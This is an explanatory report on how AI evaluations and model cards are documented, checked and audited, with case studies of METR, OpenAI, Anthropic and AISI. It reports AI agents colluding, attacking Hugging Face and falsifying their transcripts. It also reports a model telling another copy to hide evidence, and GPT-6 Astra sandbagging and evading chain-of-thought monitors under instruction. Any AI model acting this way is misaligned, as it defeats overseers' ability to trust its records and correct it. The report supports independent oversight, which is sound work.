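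Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks. The concern about helping other companies is plausible, but the public can't judge that without knowing what the causes are. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full version and report whether it supports the doubling.

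A company will find it harder to invent reasons for secrecy if it must agree on the permitted reasons before it sees the draft. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes such an arrangement, announced in October 2026. Six METR employees can publish assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

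### Held-out tests

A held-out test set lets an evaluator check a capability score without publishing its questions. The evaluator writes one pool of questions, splits it at random, releases one part and keeps the other secret. It then tests the model on both. If the model gets 80% on the public part and 60% on the secret part, and both parts are large, its training data probably included the public questions or something close to them. If the split weren't random, the secret questions could just be harder.

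Running a test can expose its secret questions to the developer, because most evaluators reach a company's model through the company's own servers and have to send the questions there. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back its fully secret set. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator usually can't check. Evaluators should therefore treat a set of questions as less secret after each use and keep fresh ones in reserve.

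In principle, the two sides could run the test inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

### Secure rooms

Some evidence is too sensitive to send to anyone, but a company can let a few people read it on its premises. Other industries already do this, and Charnock and colleagues describe many of the precautions. The company screens the visitors and has them sign a confidentiality agreement. It gives them accounts that open only the material they need and expire automatically, and it logs every file they open. The visitors take away their conclusions and whatever notes the agreement allows.

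The room protects the company's secrets, but visitors may still miss relevant files if the company chooses what they see. Visitors should be able to ask for other files, and to report publicly if the company refuses.

### What a published hash can prove

If Larch 3's developer preregisters its evaluation by publishing the test plan, the plan may reveal the tasks. Publishing a hash of the plan instead lets the developer commit to the plan while keeping it secret.

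A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64. The word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change to the input is obvious. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to an unknown file, or to make two different files with the same string. The developer would use it like this:

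1. Write the full plan, including the tasks, budget, scoring rule and threshold.
2. Add a long random string to the file.
3. Calculate the hash and publish it somewhere that records the date and that the developer can't edit.
4. Run the test.
5. Give the file to the public, or to a trusted reviewer if it is too dangerous to publish. Whoever has the file calculates its hash and compares it with the published one.

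The random string keeps people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a threshold in whole percentages, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

A matching hash proves that this exact file existed when the developer published the hash. If the file sets the threshold at 20%, the developer can't have raised it to 20% later. An evaluator can use the same method to show that it did not swap its secret questions after seeing a model's answers.

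But a match doesn't prove that the developer followed the plan, or that anything in the file is true. A hash also doesn't prevent the tricks that can defeat any preregistration, such as testing the model privately first or registering several plans. A public register would expose the spare plans only if the developer had to file them all there under its own name. And if the developer never discloses the file, readers can't learn its contents from the hash.

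### How much access, and how much trust

Evaluators often describe their access in vague terms such as "early access" or "deep access". Charnock and colleagues separate it into access to the model, information about the model, and time, and they combine the first two into three levels. Time before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week.

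| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data as well, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | A large gain in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

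Each increase in access lets evaluators rule out more explanations for a low score. With black-box access, evaluators may have to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model gets it right. With grey-box access, they can often read the probability directly, which makes the result less noisy. The risks to the developer also grow, since evaluators could use those probabilities to infer the model's size.

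Good access doesn't guarantee a reliable conclusion. An evaluator with full access to Larch 3's internals would still have to take the developer's word that no other tests took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

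At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all the most advanced AI. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company.

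AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted than at lower levels, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues want companies and funders to pay for research and pilot projects to make both levels possible. For now, every audit has to assume at some point that the company is not hiding anything important. An audit report should state where it makes that assumption, since a reader could otherwise take "independently audited" to mean AAL-4 when the auditors reached only AAL-1.

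### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can establish with good access and how much they still have to take on trust. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, interviewed nine researchers and used about $400,000 of free model credits.

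METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they collaborated and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of these, on whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed shortly before that a full investigation of such an incident should cover root causes and remedies, and had acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

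OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the attack. After METR noted in its drafts that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR tested this set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, and METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

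With these records, METR could confirm that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It attributed roughly 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though it couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models.

METR could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. It had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. It saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but it relied on OpenAI's word that they hadn't. The agents had also falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. METR found only minor tests of this kind, but it couldn't exclude more ambitious tampering that had left no trace. A checker who relies on transcripts to verify a score faces the same problem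 if the model can alter its own records.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that METR sometimes took a while to notice. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented what other agents had done. METR was probably right to accept this risk and disclose it, because the alternative was to read far less of the evidence.

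OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others, using curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. The report states on its first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

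METR said it worried that a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It still stood by its factual claims and conclusions.

OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims. A reader can cite METR for what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not for OpenAI's account of how well it responded.

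## How complete are the documents published today?

Few published documents contain as much as the completed card for Larch 3. Researchers have measured the shortfall in five surveys that differ widely in size and method. In the largest, Reuel and colleagues used the EvalEval Evaluation Cards platform to check about 102,000 results. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports while designing the audit card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports with the STREAM standard.

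The other two surveys grade whole companies, and only some of their criteria concern evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on their safety practices.

| Survey | Sample | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026 | Software checks which fields have an entry |
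| Staufer and colleagues | 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025 | 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine kinds of information |
| Reed and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks in three reports from April to June 2025 | Each criterion fully, partly or not satisfied |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies' flagship models as of May 2025 | Yes or no on 100 indicators, about nine of them on evaluations |
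| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Letter grades; six of 37 indicators cover risk assessment |

The surveys done by hand probably overstate how much the industry discloses. Reed and colleagues picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time, partly because some other companies had published too little to compare. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part, but only seven submitted information. The team researched six others itself. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score.

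### The surveyors' interests

Both company indexes have conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the transparency index's main authors, started a job at Google, one of the graded companies, in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that all scores were final by then and that a co-author independently reviewed his work. Their timeline lists a single period, September to December, for final scoring, checks with the companies and publication, so outsiders can't confirm that scoring ended before he started. The team also used software built on Anthropic's Claude to look for information about six companies, including Anthropic, although people reviewed everything it found.

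The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and poor grades support its case for stronger rules. Elsewhere in the index, it marks companies on whether they answered its questionnaire and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither counts towards the risk assessment grade, but the questionnaire answers supplied some of the evidence for that grade, and four of the nine companies didn't respond. The institute left the grading to seven outside experts, chosen partly for having no conflicts of interest. One of them runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

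The other surveys have smaller ties. One author of the EvalEval paper receives research funding from OpenAI and Google, among other sources. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, and Reuel worked on both the audit card and the EvalEval platform. People who design a reporting standard are likely to notice when reports don't meet it.

### Could an outsider rerun the test?

Reuel and colleagues looked for the minimum settings needed to repeat a test. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their data, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For benchmarks that test agents, every combination lacked the plan for the run and its limits.

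Developers' reports were less complete than outsiders'. In the 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and developers 0.0%.

These numbers overstate how much developers conceal, because the platform collects results only from leaderboards, direct contributions and the records of a few common testing programs, and can miss settings published elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues argue that any platform using the same sources would have the same gaps. That is true, but it doesn't tell us what other sources contain. The 0.0% shows that developers don't publish their settings where software can collect them, though a patient reader might find more.

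The surveys in which people read the documents suggest that even a patient reader would often find information missing. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies, all except the image company Midjourney, published results on their model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that others would need to reproduce those results, and only IBM did so for tests of risks. Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in any of the three reports they reviewed, even though these came from leading developers and described some of their most important safety tests.

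None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed contamination, meaning how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Readers of all 12 sets of capability results therefore couldn't tell how many of the questions the model had already seen. This record is even worse than the one for test prompts, which a developer may have good reason to withhold when the test is about weapons. It's harder to see what danger would come from disclosing contamination.

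### What the scores mean

Reuel and colleagues also checked how well the public record explains each benchmark, including what it measures and its limits. The median completeness was 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Benchmark results were always present, but no benchmark had a note on whether anyone still maintained it.

This figure partly reflects how the platform collects its data. Much of the information about benchmarks comes from cards that a separate program writes, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark was therefore probably among the 424 without a card, and its fields may be blank even if its creators had published the information. The figure could also change quickly. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* invites benchmark creators to fill in missing information and anyone to report an error, and the platform records each correction.

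The comparison with STREAM is a better guide to what careful readers would find missing from a safety report. Two analysts independently checked most of the benchmarks, and all three authors then settled disagreements together. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The table counts the criteria each report met at least partly for its best-documented benchmark.

| Report | Criteria met | Something it omitted | Something it included |
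|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 | Confidence intervals on a virology test | Human experts' scores on that test |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | An example from a private test of bioweapons knowledge | A threshold for each benchmark |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Human experts' scores | Confidence intervals on the virology test |

The same report can be much more complete for one test than for another. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 criteria for its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test.

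Google's omission had the greatest effect on how readers would interpret the results. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison. Even so, the human scores would have given readers a much more serious impression of the model's abilities.

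Anthropic's private test had 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether a model had to recall a fact or plan a procedure, and only planning would be much help to someone with access to a library. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats.

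Developers could fix many of these problems by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, including eight that were met in full. The other seven are harder because no report provided an example to copy. They include example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's thresholds came close to such a statement, but its report didn't explain how results on several tests would combine to raise or lower the estimate of risk.

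All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers weren't ignoring it. The comparison covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and three reports from one spring can't represent the industry in 2026.

### Whether anyone else has checked

In the EvalEval data, 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark have results from only one source. That source is usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard, rather than the model's developer. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

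Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often a second score disagrees with the first, 7.2% and 51.9%. Both count a difference of more than 5% as disagreement, but the percentages differ because they have different denominators.

The 7.2% is a share of all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party. There are about 900 of these (1.8% of 49,865), so about 65 showed a disagreement. But two parties can test the same model on the same benchmark and publish metrics that can't be compared, such as first-attempt accuracy and pass@5. These pairs can't show a disagreement, but they would still count in the denominator.

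In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported on the same metric. The scores were more than 5% apart in 94 of those groups, or 51.9%. This percentage is the appropriate figure for judging how far to trust a score reported by only one organisation, because it includes only cases where a disagreement could have shown up.

These differences don't mean that half of all published scores are wrong. The 181 groups are a tiny and probably unusual part of the data, since outsiders choose which results to recheck. Some of the differences are also due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. Different harnesses and settings could explain many of the others, but readers usually can't check because the settings are missing.

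The reports that Staufer and colleagues scored gave even less information about the terms on which outside testers worked. The reports averaged 1.25 out of 2 for what the evaluation covered and 1.15 for how the testers did it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the testers.

Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access, and the other seven had only the minimum. Only three had anything on integrity, and all three were developers' own documents, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports by outside evaluators, six of them from AISI and METR, had nothing on integrity.

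These results are now mostly out of date. The newest of the 20 reports is from February 2025, ten months before the AI Evaluator Forum published its disclosure standard. METR has since described its funding and personal ties in some detail.

More recent evidence suggests outside checking is still limited. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the parties they had hired to test for risks. A year later, the Future of Life Institute reported that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. It noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely.

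The institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers praised OpenAI for the breadth of its tests, and one praised Anthropic's work on autonomous research and deceptive behaviour. But none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index.

A company might get an F because it didn't test its model or because it tested it but didn't disclose that. The institute acknowledges that public information often doesn't show which. Panel members could also choose how much weight to give each indicator, so a C+ from one may not mean the same as a C+ from another.

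### Late and missing documents

A document is also less useful if it appears after people have started using the model. Wan and colleagues gave credit for a risk evaluation only if the company had run it before release and published the results together with the model. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met this condition. The other nine companies didn't, but the yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish between those that published late, published too little or never ran the tests.

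Several releases in 2025 caused disputes over late or missing cards. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March but published its first model card on 16 April, and the version that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card about six weeks later.

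Even three weeks is a long delay for a document meant to inform people about a new model. ARC Prize's table helped correct the misleading comparison of GPT-6 Astra's scores quickly only because the table was already public. A card that arrives weeks later has to change opinions people have already formed, and it can't inform a customer's decision to start using the model.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 summary of what companies had disclosed by 3 June shows that missing information is still common outside the leading companies. Reviewers found little or nothing to assess in the risk evaluations of the four companies that failed. The summary doesn't compare document dates with release dates, so it doesn't show whether delays have become shorter.

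The institute also points out a delay that release dates don't capture, because companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. OpenAI was the only one of the nine to disclose how its external testing related to this period, and it said the testing finished only after the model had been in broad internal use for some time. A card published on launch day can therefore be too late for risks inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an internal research model, so a rule requiring a card at public release would not have required one before the attack.

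### Complete documents and good tests

The surveys count different problems, such as a missing temperature setting, a benchmark without a description or a company that names no outside tester, so their results can't be combined into one percentage for the whole industry. But they agree on which information is scarcest. Developers nearly always publish scores and usually describe what they tested. They often leave out the settings and comparisons needed to interpret the scores, and until recently even independent evaluators disclosed almost nothing about the terms they worked under.

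It is less clear whether reporting is getting better. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had replaced or changed all but nine of the 100 indicators and made several of them stricter, so much of the fall could come from the stricter indicators. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they didn't measure it. In the audit card survey, four Google documents released during 2024 averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2, which suggests that quality depended more on who wrote each document than on any steady trend.

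High scores may also reflect effort put into documentation. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores, the companies could clarify or add to their disclosures. The average score rose by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The extra information helps readers, but it doesn't mean the companies had done more testing. IBM scored 95 overall and earned every point for risk evaluation, so its documents are unusually informative, but its model isn't necessarily safer than Anthropic's or its tests more demanding.

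All the surveys except the Future of Life Institute's scored only what the documents disclosed, and a complete document can describe a poor test. The institute's panel tried to judge the quality of testing, but the institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

The virology test in OpenAI's o3 report shows that a properly reported result can still mislead. The report stated that the model had to choose a single correct answer to each question, and that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, and OpenAI could have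 filled in every field on an evaluation card for the easier version without revealing that o3 was more capable.

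## What have organisations learned by publishing evaluations?

The surveys counted what was missing from published documents. Publishers' own accounts also describe how tests went wrong, what outside testers couldn't check and what needed correcting later. Companies want to look careful, but they have little reason to invent mistakes, so their admissions are fairly good evidence.

### Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5

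Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) mostly compares the model with other Anthropic models. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not to making new ones. It reasoned that the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the higher danger level. That reasoning is easy to follow, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too.

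Anthropic also reported that its internal measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period, and that outside testing was consistent with this. METR's later study estimated that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. The two findings could both be true, because the card counts only the speed gained from AI and not, for example, from extra staff or computing power, a distinction readers could easily miss.

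The summary includes several unfavourable results. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled the topic of biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. But the summary describes most changes with words such as "slightly" and "comparable", so readers have to look further into the card to find out how large the changes were.

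The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is more flattering. It reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through simulated situations to look for misconduct. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios. The announcement names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers. In it, Anthropic also acknowledges that its alignment testing "still has limits", even after the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

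Readers still have to work out for themselves how far to trust some results in the announcement. For example, Anthropic asked the model to cut loading times across a web app, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 99.6% for the success rate. All 40 attempts also seem to have been on the same app, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

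### OpenAI's short and long documents on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a *Safety overview* (2026) and a system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The overview makes seven numbered points in under 1,000 words, and the system card is about 40 times as long.

Four of the seven headings in the overview describe improvements and one describes wider monitoring. The other two cover bad news, that Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own risk framework and that its behaviour is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

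The overview explains the monitoring problem in detail that a short public summary could easily have left out. OpenAI looks for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra has more control over this text than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got through certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

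The overview gives very little detail on method. It mentions a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It gives no confidence intervals, and it refers to external testing without naming a tester.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supplies some of what is missing, including details that change how a reader should interpret the overview. For example, the overview describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol. One of the tests behind this claim used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. The card says the earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. The comparison probably exaggerates Astra's improvement, though the scores alone can't show by how much.

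Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. They are a good check on whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks, but they don't remove the older models' disadvantage. The card also gives 95% confidence intervals for this test and names Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for attacking AI systems, as an outside collaborator on another test.

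In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 19% of the time, compared with about 98% at the old rate. For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, which counts the model as successful only if it resists every attack within the attacker's budget. A card should make clear whether it reports resistance to each attack or to all of them, because a model that resists more than 99% of attacks can still leave a persistent attacker with a good chance of succeeding.

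The system card reprints the overview as its first section, but the two copies no longer match. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of alignment to warn that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card's copy of the overview now has a sentence pointing readers to these limitations, including that Astra may recognise a test. The separate overview lacks that sentence, so someone who reads only that version sees the claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol without the warning. A plain summary is useful, but a publisher that also keeps it on a separate page has to correct it there too.

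### What outside testers could do

METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, half the time that an independent evaluation often needs according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. METR tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

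METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testing the model can help answer the first question, but no set of tasks could answer the second, because it concerns what happened inside Anthropic. METR also stated that it wasn't verifying Anthropic's compliance with its own policy thresholds or assessing the model's alignment. Without that statement, a customer who saw METR's name in the launch announcement might assume that METR had endorsed the model's overall safety.

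METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This arrangement is weaker than one that limits the developer to correcting factual errors, although METR could withhold its approval.

Three months earlier, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under different terms. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and answers to questions about its internal practices. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had described the same right of approval as an exception when it reported on GPT-5 in August 2025.

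METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Because of this power, METR warned that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". In practice, the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result. Other evaluators should include this kind of note, because a developer that blocks nothing in one evaluation could still block conclusions in the next under the same terms.

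When METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon for Sol, it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR's conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research may well be right, but it isn't quite the independent measurement that METR set out to make.

Readers can judge this sort of dependence better when an evaluator lists its evidence by source. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR listed public and non-public evidence separately. The public evidence included the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and early results from the MirrorCode benchmark. The non-public evidence included Anthropic's internal review of the report and some of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. Outsiders could check the public evidence and would know what non-public evidence to ask for.

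### When fewer bad findings are more worrying

METR's experience with Sol also changed its view of what testing before release could establish. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. In incidents OpenAI reported, Sol had even tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and disclosed the behaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse.

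If the next model showed far less misconduct, training might have made it more honest, or it might have taught the model to avoid detection, which could make it more dangerous. A test of the finished model would give the same result in both cases. METR argues that outsiders can tell the difference only with deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a company's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing signs of worse problems. METR would also study whether internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much automation is speeding up progress. Its output already seems to be moving in this direction. It lists nine evaluation reports on models from 2025 and only two from 2026, when it also ran two broader risk assessment exercises with companies. The new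 approach could answer more important questions, but outsiders can't repeat work that depends on a company's private records, whereas they can run new tests on a model once it is on sale.

### Testing the version that people will use

An outside test can also become outdated before the product is released. After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them and reported that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed the fix. The Transformer newsletter article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

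A card that mentioned only that AISI had tested the safeguards would have given readers too much confidence, because AISI's successful attack was on the earlier configuration. OpenAI may have fixed the problem completely, but the card should still state which version each outside tester examined and whether anything changed afterwards.

Cards should also give the length of outside tests. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the published figures and notes that many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. An AI model did much of the research and a person only spot-checked it, so the compilation is a weak source for individual figures.

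### How AISI prepares for short deadlines

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published while it was still called the AI Safety Institute (before February 2025), sets out three tiers of testing as a response to tight deadlines. A worrying result in one tier leads to more intensive work in the next. AISI presented the tiers as a goal it was still working towards.

| Tier | Work | Time |
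|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks including checks and the report |
| Standard | Customised elicitation, new attacks and some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of people using the model | Several weeks |

By these estimates, METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 would have been enough for standard tests but probably not for elevated ones.

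Testing in tiers saves money and time, since studies with people are too slow and expensive to run for every danger. But if the lighter tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody starts the more careful ones. AISI acknowledged this as an open problem, and its later work on token budgets showed one way it could happen. A first test with a small token budget may stop every run before the model can succeed.

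AISI also preregisters its tests in the demanding way that the International Network later described, which leaves more of a short testing window for running them. It does not fix the final prompts and settings in advance, because testers need to adapt them to the new model.

Developers could make the testing window more useful by providing what AISI asked for: a version of the model trained to help with any request, a way to switch off its safeguards, a way to train it further, and conversations with staff who know how to get the best performance from it. AISI was also considering testing mostly on an earlier, similar model. That would give evaluators more time, but someone would have to show that the two models were similar enough.

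AISI has its own secrets to protect, so it wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and it gave each company and each testing exercise a code name. It didn't think the science was ready for evaluators to certify a model as safe, so a government test shouldn't be read as a safety certificate.

### What developers correct after publication

Developers have started to put change logs at the front of their system cards. A logged correction can matter even when it alters only a few words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May, and on 3 June the company changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section. Anyone who read the card before the correction would have thought the model achieved its result on a much smaller budget than it had. Even if the score was accurate, comparing it with another model's score could have led them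 to the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer log. Some entries were trivial, such as the capitalisation of footnotes or a score that fell from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changed the benchmark name OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified throughout. Anthropic also added the word "frontier" to its description of a commitment about "all future models" that exceeded an earlier model's capabilities, and said this matched the original commitment's wording. The added word narrows the promise, and readers can ask about it because the log shows the text before and after the change.

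OpenAI's log for GPT-6 Astra is less helpful on this point. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had configured the test incorrectly. The log gives the date and the reason but not the old and new scores. A journalist who had quoted the original figures would have to find a saved copy of the card to learn how far off they were.

The log also has no entry for the changes to Astra's hallucination rate that TNW reported. OpenAI may have published that figure somewhere other than the card. If so, the company needs a log for each place where it publishes scores.

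A useful correction entry would give the date, the old and new text, the reason for the change, and who found the error. Neither the HealthBench entry nor the token-budget entry identifies who found the error. That information would help readers judge whether the company's own checks catch errors or whether it relies on outsiders to report them.

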